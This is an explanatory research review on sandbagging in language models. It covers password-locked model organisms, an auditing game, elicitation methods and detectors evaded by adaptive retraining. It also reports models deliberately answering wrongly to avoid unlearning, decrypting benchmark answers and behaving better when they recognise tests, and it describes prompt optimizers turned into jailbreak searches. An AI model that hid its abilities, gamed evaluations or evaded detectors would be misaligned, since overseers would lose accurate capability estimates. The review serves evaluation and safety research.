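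Developers can use password-locked models to check whether an elicitation method works, but only for abilities they can already observe. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that can learn from a month of experience, but whose developers can't train it to display this skill. They couldn't build a locked version to test their methods on, so they couldn't estimate d for that ability.

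## Can prompt search expose a model trained to hide its ability?

Hand-written prompts have not reliably exposed models trained to hide an ability, and no published study appears to have run an automated prompt optimizer on such models. The most detailed evidence comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. In the game it describes, a red team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to find the sandbaggers. The blue team did worse than random guessing.

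### The rules of the game

Each team had three or four people. The red team trained the models and chose the tests. The blue team, which knew nothing about that training, had to state how likely each model was to be sandbagging, overall and on each test. A referee enforced the rules.

Both sandbaggers were password-locked models, so the red team could prove that the ability remained. Each had to score at least 10 points higher with its password on at least one test. The benign models had to score no more than 5 points below the models they were made from. The red team could also train odd but harmless habits into any model, so the blue team couldn't win just by noticing that a model had been fine-tuned.

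- **Cedar** (sandbagging) was Llama 3.3 70B, trained to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on a wide range of tasks.
- **Oak** (sandbagging) was also Llama 3.3 70B, but underperformed only on hacking exercises with tools. It overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions.
- **Baobab** (benign) was a different model with Oak's odd habits.
- **Maple** (benign) sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic in the middle of its reasoning.
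- **Yew** (benign) was Llama 3.1 8B with 300 extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with a small model's scores.

The tests covered general reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), programming (BigCodeBench), hacking (Intercode CTF), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models, using up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. It did not learn its phase-one results before phase two. It could compare each model with an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B, but not with the other four models.

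To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%. It also had to support every accusation with evidence that the referee found clear enough. The table shows the team's overall estimates.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Phase one | Phase two, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
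| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two models in phase two. After phase one, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the team probably exaggerated its confidence, but it also ranked the models incorrectly, judging Cedar the least suspicious of the five.

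The blue team had done better in an earlier trial game. In 40 person-hours, it caught the sandbagger Tarun and cleared all three benign models, though it gave the other sandbagger, Beren, only a 49% probability of sandbagging. Tarun had learned from examples in which a model was told to make mistakes, and some of its errors looked deliberate, such as dropping the last row of a table for no reason. For the final game, the red team trained its sandbaggers on the output of a weaker model, whose mistakes are genuine. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

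### What the prompts showed

Most of the blue team's phase-one estimates came from prompting. The team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts and looked for surprising improvements. Some prompts encouraged effort, claimed to switch off a performance limit, or told the model to be a famous physicist or programmer. Others should not have helped, including a prayer, psalms from the King James Bible and instructions to imitate a very weak model. The team reasoned that a psalm should not make an honest model do better, so an improvement would suggest that the usual prompt was suppressing the model's performance.

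However, unrelated text sometimes also raised the scores of benign models. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Oak gained the most overall, but its results overlapped with those of the benign models. The comparison with Llama 3.1 8B didn't help, because different benign models responded to different prompts.

The one correct accusation on a specific test came after a prompt raised Oak's hacking score by eight points, a gain that luck could produce. Suppose a prompt with no real effect switches one answer in five between right and wrong, with gains and losses equally likely. On 100 questions, the best of 16 such prompts would appear to gain about eight points on average. The blue team had to judge 21 pairs of model and test, and trying 16 prompts on each would make 336 comparisons. If no prompt had a real effect, about 17 comparisons would still look significant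 at the usual 5% level, half of them as improvements. Taylor and colleagues report that the team struggled to run enough repetitions to be confident in the results.

Worked examples were misleading in a different way, because they could raise a model's score without revealing a hidden ability. Maple won or drew only 5% of its tic-tac-toe games, but 48% after the blue team showed it a transcript of a successful game. The team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging. But the opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so Maple could do well by copying the transcript. The transcript also showed Maple how to call the game's tools correctly.

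After the game, the researchers found that the average gain from prompting did not differ significantly between tests on which a model was sandbagging and tests on which it was not. One prompt, which told the model never to answer correctly, lowered the sandbagging models' scores less than the others', but this may be because their scores had less room to fall. Prompting was informative when the researchers compared each sandbagging model with the original model it was made from, since the sandbagging models generally gained more, but an outside evaluator would rarely have an honest version of the same model for comparison.

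Asking the models directly doesn't work well either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models from the game. Cedar denied that it was password-locked, while unmodified Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three questions and Llama 3.1 8B on six.

### What an automated search might have changed

People wrote all 16 prompts, and no program revised them based on the scores. The game therefore shows that a small set of hand-written prompts failed, but not whether an optimizer would have found one that worked.

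An optimizer would have had a good chance of exposing Tarun's hidden ability. After the trial game, the researchers discovered that a prompt telling Tarun to be "helpful, harmless and honest" reliably restored its programming ability and had no effect on the original model. The blue team had missed this under time pressure. An optimizer testing many short instructions on programming questions could easily have tried a similar one, and Tarun's score would have risen.

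Cedar would have been harder to expose with prompt search. The red team had noticed that early versions improved a lot with worked examples, so it trained the final version to underperform even with two or five examples in the prompt and with a variety of system prompts, including a pirate and a terse Russian teacher. Cedar's password was three reserved tokens, which have no meaning in ordinary text, placed before the system prompt. An optimizer that writes instructions in English would never propose that password, though it might still have found another prompt that revealed the hidden ability.

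GEPA and similar optimizers would also have had trouble because they learn from a model's mistakes, and Cedar's mistakes resembled those of a weak model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, Cedar treated the trombones as one item and answered 8 instead of 11. An optimizer that read this transcript might add a rule to check the quantity of each item. The rule would help Cedar, but also an honest 8-billion-parameter model. The search could raise Cedar's score this way without reaching the hidden ability.

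Oak underperformed when the scaffold indented tool descriptions by the usual four spaces, and recovered when it indented them by two. An optimizer that rewrites only the instructions can't change the indentation. One that edits the whole scaffold, like *Meta-Harness*, could, though it might find a simpler fix first. Oak often failed by using the wrong field name in a tool call, and the red team noted that changing the software to accept the wrong name might remove most of the performance gap. A coding agent reading the error messages would probably notice this mistake.

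But a better search might not have helped the blue team win. Optimizers raise the scores of honest models too, often by more than the eight points that made Oak look suspicious. The blue team already had too many false alarms, and larger gains on Baobab and Yew could have made that problem worse.

The closest experiments tested models restricted in other ways. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) applied several automated searches to models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove knowledge. In one search, a language model wrote text to add to the test questions, then used the tested model's accuracy to try to improve that text. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) report in *Locket* that adversarial prompts can get past password locks, but their locked models refused to answer instead of giving wrong answers.

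### One correct demonstration

Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. For each test, the blue team looked for a question that Claude Opus 4 reliably answered correctly and the suspect model reliably got wrong. It then fine-tuned the suspect model on Claude's solution to that single question, for up to 64 passes, and kept the version that scored highest on the test.

The table shows some of the results, in percent. The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking exercises or train Yew at all, so the researchers obtained those figures after the game.

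| Model | Test | Before | After one demonstration | With password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | BIG-Bench Hard | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Cedar | Intercode CTF | 31 | 59 | 58 |
| Cedar | GPQA Diamond | 37 | 54 | 45 |
| Oak | Intercode CTF | 28 | 64 | 41 |
| Baobab (benign) | GPQA Diamond | 55 | 65 | – |
| Baobab (benign) | Tic-tac-toe | 28 | 98 | – |
| Maple (benign) | Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 59 | – |
| Yew (benign) | GPQA Diamond | 26 | 35 | – |

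One demonstration was probably enough because Cedar and Oak already had the skills. A single solution can't teach a model graduate-level science, but it can make the model more likely to answer as it does when unlocked.

The benign models improved because they had not been performing at their best either. A demonstration can show a model how to format an answer, call a tool or work through a problem carefully. In tic-tac-toe, the demonstration also supplied the winning moves. Some of the smaller gains may be luck, since the blue team compared several versions of each model on the test and reported the best. This may also partly explain why the sandbaggers scored higher after training than with their passwords.

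A demonstration from a different kind of task worked on Cedar but not on Oak. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed on almost everything. Training Oak on reasoning or programming questions did not raise its hacking score. The blue team saw no improvement and wrongly lowered its estimate for Oak from 93% to 49%. Training on about 4,000 examples to stop the models from refusing harmful requests did not restore the hidden ability in either sandbagger, although this method had worked on locked models in earlier research.

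An evaluator therefore needs a correct solution to the dangerous task or to a very similar one. This is feasible for a short exam question. For an open-ended research project, there may be no good demonstration, and fine-tuning on another model's solutions could disrupt a reasoning model's way of working. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but a model could defeat it by failing so consistently that there are no successes to reward.

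### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why its score was low. If one demonstration raises a hacking score from 28% to 64%, a safety decision should use the higher figure, whether the model was hiding its ability or just making formatting errors. An increase in a benign model's score also corrects an underestimate, provided the demonstration didn't give away the answers.

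Detection is harder because the evaluator has to tell these explanations apart. On the tests other than tic-tac-toe, no benign model gained more than 10 points from one demonstration, while Cedar gained at least 17 on three tests and Oak gained 36 on the hacking exercises. A rule that flagged any gain above 15 points on those tests would have classified all five models in this game correctly. But choosing that threshold required knowing the answers, and a benign model that had trouble with a tool could easily exceed it on another test.

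Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus for now on removing sandbagging by training models on the tasks being tested. They still consider detection important, partly to check that such training has worked.

Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, came closest to detecting Cedar in phase one. The blue team trained them to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. Cedar's scores were high on many tests, but the team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. The probes also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had planned, and did not reveal Oak's sandbagging.

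The game may overstate how well fine-tuning would work on a model that sandbags to serve its own goals. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, and the effects of that training may be easier to undo than a strategy tied to a model's goals. A model with such a strategy might perform well during training to protect its hidden behavior, then underperform again elsewhere. But a model that has to work out when and how to fail might reveal this in its written reasoning, which Cedar never did.

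The two games used ten models in all and one blue team, too few to estimate how often any method would succeed. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same Llama model. The tests had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to notice in open-ended work.

### Sandbaggers that adapt

A detector that works on a sandbagging model can fail after someone retrains that model. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fail grade-school mathematics problems when the prompt contained a note about an external audit. At first, a detector that looked only at the models' answers could tell which were given with the note, scoring 0.978 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After two rounds of retraining to evade this detector, its score fell to 0.560, while the note still lowered accuracy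 by 40 points. When the researchers repeated the final training eight times, seven of the models sandbagged and the detector missed all seven.

They retrained the models against only this one simple detector. A probe trained to tell a sandbagger from the original model also flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models, so it had learned to recognize fine-tuning rather than sandbagging.

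Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations failed here too. Soopal and colleagues trained one sandbagger on 50 correct solutions without the audit note, and its accuracy with the note went from 4% to 1%. In a smaller test of another model, on 25 questions, solutions that included the note raised accuracy from 4% to 24%. Cedar underperformed by default, so ordinary demonstrations trained it under the conditions in which it sandbagged. But these models underperformed only when the note was present, and training without it did not change that behavior. An evaluator who uses demonstrations should therefore keep everything else about the test the same, including the system prompt and tool format.

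Eight other models in the paper lost between 40 and 84.5 points from the audit note when the system prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a fixed answer format. With a shorter system prompt without those instructions, the note had little effect on most of them, and the largest drop was 10 points. The locks had been tested with the longer prompt when they were built and did not carry over to the shorter one. A search that varied the system prompt might well have exposed these models, even if it never removed the note.

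### Changing attention heads

An evaluator with access to a model's weights can also try to restore its abilities by intervening inside the network. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in transformers. They gave four models 400 academic questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They then mapped which heads tended to vary together and sorted the heads into groups.

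Connections within the groups were weaker when the models were sandbagging, in all four models and with four ways of forming the groups. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections, just before the model answered, recovered some of the hidden performance. It worked better than switching off the same number of heads chosen at random, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly.

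The researchers then used correct demonstrations to train small adjustments to only the selected heads. They tested this on password-locked Mistral models, some of which also had circuit breaking, a defense that makes the hidden ability harder to recover. The table shows percent accuracy without the password. The base models had only general training on text, while the instruct models were also trained to follow instructions.

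| Method | Locked base model | Locked instruct model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the two models with ordinary locks, five worked examples recovered far more than fine-tuning did, the reverse of what happened with Cedar. Cedar's training had included prompts with worked examples, which may explain why such prompts helped so little. The demonstrations used for fine-tuning came from general academic questions, and results varied widely between runs, so fine-tuning may be able to recover more than Niyigaba and colleagues found. Evaluators should try both methods, since prompting can succeed where a particular round of training fails.

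Two papers from August 2026 also restored hidden abilities without changing the weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that its method worked as well as fine-tuning on eleven locked models. On three models that other researchers had locked, the method recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two Mistral models but only 44% in a Gemma model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) restored ability by copying in the internal state that a prompt containing the password produces. An evaluator would need to know the password to do this, so the technique is more useful for studying how locked models work than for unlocking models whose password is unknown.

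The attention-head method doesn't require a password, but it does require comparing the model when it answers honestly with the same model when it sandbags. The researchers could produce both behaviors by changing the instructions. If a model hides its ability without being told to, an evaluator may not know of any prompt that makes it answer honestly.

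## Can the wording of a test make a model underperform?

Released models that nobody trained to hide an ability can also perform far below their ability if a document in the test gives them a reason to underperform. In one experiment, such documents, written by an automated search, lowered a model's accuracy on simple arithmetic from 97.8% to 4.0%. It is less clear whether the models were sandbagging or doing what the document asked, and whether anything similar happens in ordinary tests.

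### A search for lower scores

Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, gave each model a command line and a folder with two files. One file contained the questions, and the other described the evaluation and what would follow from the result. The models read the description in every trial. Chaudhary compared three versions of it:

- a control version, in which a low score would lead to unlearning (training that removes knowledge), so the model had a reason to do well
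- a short hand-written warning, in which a high score would lead to unlearning
- an optimized version, which the search developed from the hand-written warning

This search aimed for the lowest score. In each round, an attacker model read the current document and the earlier results and wrote a more persuasive version, which Chaudhary tested on 20 questions. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if accuracy fell below 50%, and Chaudhary kept the document that produced the lowest accuracy. The selected documents were longer and more alarming than the hand-written warning. They cited invented incidents and technical details, and presented the loss of ability as imminent and permanent.

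Chaudhary then tested three models on 600 questions with each document, or on all 164 problems for the coding test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and document | Arithmetic | Word problems | Academic questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, control | 99.8 | 94.7 | 80.3 | 87.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, hand-written | 99.7 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, optimized | 26.5 | 17.5 | 57.3 | 86.6 |
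| GPT-4o-mini, control | 97.8 | 93.2 | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, hand-written | 97.8 | 93.8 | 78.8 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, optimized | 4.0 | 39.8 | 68.2 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, control | 98.2 | 96.0 | 73.5 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, hand-written | 93.8 | 93.7 | 72.2 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, optimized | 8.3 | 23.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 |

The hand-written warning never changed a score by more than five points. The optimized documents lowered 11 of the 12 scores by more than 13 points. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's coding score, which fell by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. An evaluator who tried only the hand-written warning would have concluded that these models don't respond to such threats.

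The search stopped at the first score below 50%, so these results don't show how far wording can lower a model's score, despite the paper's title. Scores on 20 questions were also unreliable. GPT-4o-mini answered 40% of the academic questions correctly during the search but 68.2% in the final test.

The paper is inconsistent on several points. The introduction names GPT-4o as the attacker model, but the description of the method names Claude Opus 4. Chaudhary reports that documents optimized on arithmetic also worked on word problems without further search, but the appendix lists separate searches for the word problems. According to the abstract, models sandbagged even when their reasoning showed no awareness of the evaluation, and an analysis of their internal activity confirmed the cause. The body of the paper describes no such analysis. Of the 2,419 wrong answers it examines, only 3 came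 with reasoning that showed no sign of sandbagging.

### Strategy or obedience?

Chaudhary argues that the models chose wrong answers to protect themselves. At least some of the wrong answers were clearly deliberate. GPT-4o-mini, when asked for the sum of 26 and 760, worked out 786, then chose 767 to stay below the threshold. The arithmetic scores also point to deliberate errors. With four options per question, random guessing would score about 25%, so a model can hardly score 4% unless it recognizes the correct answers and avoids them.

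To test whether the reasoning caused the errors, Chaudhary took questions that GPT-4o-mini or Llama had answered correctly with the control document but wrongly with the optimized one. Chaudhary then replaced the model's reasoning from the optimized run with its reasoning from the control run. In 99.3% of cases, the reasoning from the optimized run showed signs of sandbagging and the swap restored the correct answer.

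The swap can't establish Chaudhary's conclusion that the models were not just following instructions. In the paper's arithmetic example, the control reasoning explicitly includes the correct answer, so the model only had to copy it. A model that had just been following the document's instructions would probably have copied it too.

The signs of sandbagging don't settle the question either. A judge model flagged reasoning that showed either strategic behavior or mere awareness of the evaluation. The judge flagged 489 of about 491 transcripts from the optimized condition on academic questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer with the control document, yet GPT-4o-mini had answered 382 of those 489 questions correctly. Chaudhary treats these as failed attempts to sandbag. In one transcript, the model announced a wrong answer and then submitted the right one, but in others it may have noticed the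 threat and ignored it.

Chaudhary also argues that an obedient model should have responded to the hand-written warning, which named a score threshold but had no effect. But that warning only stated a consequence, while at least one optimized document ordered the model to keep its score below 10%. Chaudhary adds that an obedient model would fail equally on easy and hard tests, whereas these models failed more often on arithmetic than on academic questions. But a model trying to protect itself would have just as much reason to fail on both, so this pattern doesn't favor either explanation.

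A search can also lower scores without any threat, as GEPA did with irrelevant trivia when Agrawal and colleagues reversed its objective.

The dispute over intent goes back to experiments from 2024. Van der Weij and colleagues used a system prompt that told models to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and the models did so. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, used a less direct approach. It gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and said the model would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model's score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform.

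Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (*Lessons from a Chimp*, 2025) object that the experiment by van der Weij and colleagues does not rule out a simpler explanation, that "AI models tend to follow user instructions where possible". They compare research on scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Those attempts looked successful until the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, suspect that elaborate test scenarios can prompt models in a similar way. They don't deny that models may scheme, but they want researchers to use proper control conditions and to distinguish a model's ability to do something from its tendency to do it unasked.

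One control they suggest is to keep the conflict in a scenario but give it a harmless cover story. For Chaudhary's experiment, the control could be an equally long and urgent document with instructions to score below 10% because a teacher needs examples of wrong answers. If scores fell just as far, the threat of unlearning would not be needed to explain the results.

The capability score is too low whatever the model's motive, but the motive affects how the model is likely to behave when no document calls for failure. An obedient model should then do its best, while a model that acts to avoid restrictions might still underperform if it works out what the test is for.

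### Models that underperform without an instruction

OpenAI and Apollo Research came closer to testing this with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a question-answering test in which the model was given no goal and no order to fail, but learned that a high score would have bad consequences, such as the removal of its abilities. The released version of o3 took misaligned actions, meaning it underperformed, in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% for a version from late in its capability training, before any safety training.

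The researchers also reversed the incentive, so that a low score would block deployment. During capability training, o3 reasoned more and more about being evaluated, but only when it had an incentive to fail, so mentioning a test was not enough to produce the increase. The model might still have taken the stated consequence as a hint about what the testers wanted. OpenAI found that it could not read the model's reasons for misaligned actions directly from its written reasoning.

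The same study tracked "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight that comes from outside the scenario. During training, metagaming became more common in both capability and alignment tests. In a test about falsifying records, both metagaming and misaligned actions almost disappeared between the end of capability training and release. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

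Evaluation awareness has become more common in newer models. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioral audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

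A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on an experiment in which the company suppressed a pattern of the model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from conversations. The model then mentioned testing less often and misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects. Some of the model's good behavior in the audits therefore seems to have depended on recognizing that they were tests.

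A model's results may depend more on how it interprets a test's objective than on whether it recognizes that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models handled these worse in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective or a wrong one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

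A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable models fits this finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The sentence named an objective as well as a test, which may explain its effect. peralice calls the results very tentative.

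A model that recognizes a test can also score higher. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The inflated score and the low scores in o3's test both came from models reasoning about how they would be graded.

Of these results from released models, only the o3 test concerns ability; the others concern conduct. The results show that models recognize tests and sometimes change their behavior in response, but they don't show that a released model has hidden a dangerous skill on its own initiative.

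In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* discussed evaluation awareness together with external validity, or whether test results carry over to real use. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with adversarial audits, simulated deployment, and monitoring during training and deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the simulation, which starts from real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would behave. These conversations should look less like tests. But few ordinary users ask for help with the hardest dangerous tasks, so this approach is probably better at predicting everyday behavior than at finding the most a model can do.

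### What a model's internal activity reveals

An evaluator with access to a model's weights can look for evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B to tell test prompts from real use. The probe they chose for further work scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.5 for guessing. The probe classified 94% of the prompts in one sandbagging dataset as tests, so a model could probably recognize them as artificial too. However, it also reacted to real users' mathematics questions that resembled exam questions, so it may partly detect an exam-like style.

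Nguyen and colleagues then prompted the model to sandbag on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They tried to reverse the drop in three ways and measured how much of the lost accuracy each recovered:

recovery = (accuracy after the change − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6).

Adding a sentence to the prompt that presented the situation as real deployment recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, raising accuracy to about 51%. Amplifying or suppressing individual features, which are patterns of activity that researchers have labeled by apparent meaning, recovered at most 25%. Pushing the model's activity in the direction the probe had learned recovered less than 5%. A probe can therefore detect that a model distinguishes tests from real use without giving an evaluator a way to change the model's behavior.

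One feature related to Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, nearly as much as the best feature. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from generally disrupting the sandbagging rather than from changing what the model believed about the test. The added sentence may have convinced the model that the questions were real, or the model may have treated it as a newer instruction that overrode the order to sandbag.

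### Why a winning prompt works

A prompt optimizer might find such a sentence by accident. Most prompts contain clues about who is asking and why, and the optimizer changes these along with the advice while measuring only the score.

Suppose a prompt search raises a model's score on laboratory problems from 40% to 60%. The best prompt adds a procedure for checking calculations and a line saying that a technician needs the result today. The procedure may have reduced mistakes, or the line may have made the request look real. The evaluator can't tell which by trying the prompt on new questions, but can test each addition separately. If the line about the technician raises the score to 58% by itself, the original wording was probably suppressing an ability the model already had. The evaluator would then need to repeat other tests that used the same wording, even those where the scores had looked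 plausible.

An optimizer also can't fix wording that it isn't allowed to change. Let p be the part of the prompt that the optimizer rewrites and c the rest of the test, such as the system prompt, the file names and any documents the model can open. With c fixed at c₀, the best true score a search could reach is

max { s(p, c₀) : p } ≤ max { s(p, c) : p and c }.

If c₀ gives the model a reason to fail, every prompt in the search may score poorly. Chaudhary's documents were part of c, because the model found them in a file next to the questions. Evaluators are unlikely to leave threats in a test folder, but an agent with internet access could look up its developer's published policy and learn that a high score may lead to restrictions.

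A search for low scores, like Chaudhary's, shows how much some wording can lower a model's score, but not whether the wording of a standard test does so. To find that out, an evaluator would have to give the model the same tasks in the standard format and as ordinary work requests, with equal tools and token budgets. Even equal scores would not rule out underperformance, since the model might recognize both versions as tests.

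## When does the same search become jailbreaking?

A prompt search becomes jailbreaking when its objective rewards a model for giving help that its safeguards should block. The optimizer can stay the same. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) had three standard optimizers maximize a harm rating instead of accuracy, and the average rating rose for all four models they tested. Evaluators and attackers can run the same search, so a safety test differs from an attack mostly in whether the person running it has permission and what happens to the highest-scoring prompts.

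### Changing the objective

Shamsi and colleagues replaced the usual answer key or rubric with a judge model, J, which reads a question x and the answer M(p, x) and rates from 0 to 1 how dangerous the answer looks. The optimizer then searches for the prompt

p* = arg max over p of (1/n) · [ J(x₁, M(p, x₁)) + … + J(xₙ, M(p, xₙ)) ].

This is the formula for an accuracy search with J in place of μ and without y₁ to yₙ, the information needed to check the answers. Such a search takes less expertise to set up than a capability test, because nobody has to supply correct solutions. For the same reason, a high rating doesn't show that the answers are right.

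*Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026) describes another system that uses GEPA as its search loop. A candidate can be a prompt or a piece of code that builds test inputs, and GEPA treats both as text to improve. An outside program tests each candidate on a baseline system and a modified one, such as a compressed copy of the same model. It then returns a score and a written summary.

A search for accuracy can also produce a jailbreak. Suppose an evaluator tests a model with refusal training on questions about dangerous biology and counts every refusal as a wrong answer. A prompt that stops the refusals may raise accuracy as much as one that improves the model's reasoning, and the optimizer doesn't distinguish between them. The same search on a helpful-only model has no refusals to overcome. An evaluator who runs a search on a safeguarded model should treat the winning prompt as a possible jailbreak,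 even if harm was not part of the objective.

### Three optimizers and four models

Shamsi and colleagues used the MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA optimizers from the DSPy library. SIMBA works on small batches of questions. Each search started from a one-line system prompt and used 150 harmful questions, half from HarmfulQA and half from JailbreakBench, both public collections. The researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the judge because it was not from the same family as any model they were testing. It rated clear refusals near 0, practical help with a harmful goal above 0.6 and detailed instructions above 0.9.

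The table shows the average harm rating for each model.

| Model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

The rating rose most for Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, the two models with public weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating rose more than sevenfold with SIMBA but was still the lowest of the four. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating was already high, so the search added little.

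An average rating of 0.347 might mean that Claude gave fully harmful answers to about a third of the questions and refused the rest, or that it gave borderline answers to all of them. The first case would be much more worrying. Shamsi and colleagues warn of "tail risks" in the commercial models but report only averages and a few examples.

### How reliable are the ratings?

The largest increases are far too big to be luck, but some of the smaller ones could be. The paper describes 150 questions for the search and no held-out set, and the researchers used a single random seed. If the per-question standard deviation were 0.3 and errors were independent, the best of 20 equally good prompts would appear to gain about 0.05 by luck. MIPROv2 gained only 0.057 on Claude and 0.059 on Gemini.

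The ratings also depend heavily on one judge, GPT-5.1. It both guided the search and graded the results, so a prompt that exploited its mistakes would have looked more harmful than it was. The researchers read 25 answers along with their ratings and found that the ratings matched their own judgment, but that is fewer than two answers for each of the study's 16 combinations of model and prompt. Even if they agreed with all 25 ratings, the judge could still be wrong in about 11% of cases. Seeing the rating beside each answer may also have influenced them.

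The study can't show which optimizer is most effective for jailbreaking, because the three ran with different settings. MIPROv2 ran on DSPy's "medium" setting and GEPA on "light", while SIMBA had at most four steps with 16 questions each. GEPA also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite its prompts. SIMBA did best on every model. Shamsi and colleagues rank GEPA second and MIPROv2 third, but in their table MIPROv2 beat GEPA by 0.269 on Qwen3 8B and by 0.112 on Llama 4 Maverick. They suggest that SIMBA won because it searches more aggressively, but they did not test this.

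All the searches changed the system prompt, which ordinary chatbot users usually can't edit, so the results apply more directly to people who run a model themselves or pay for programming access to it.

### What does a harm rating show about ability?

The study shows that an automated search can greatly weaken a model's refusals, but not that the models can help someone carry out a dangerous plan, because the judge rated answers without regard to correctness. It could give a high rating to detailed instructions that wouldn't work.

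The questions were also broad. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in AISI's testing, jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. An average over general harmful questions is therefore weak evidence about the areas that developers guard most closely.

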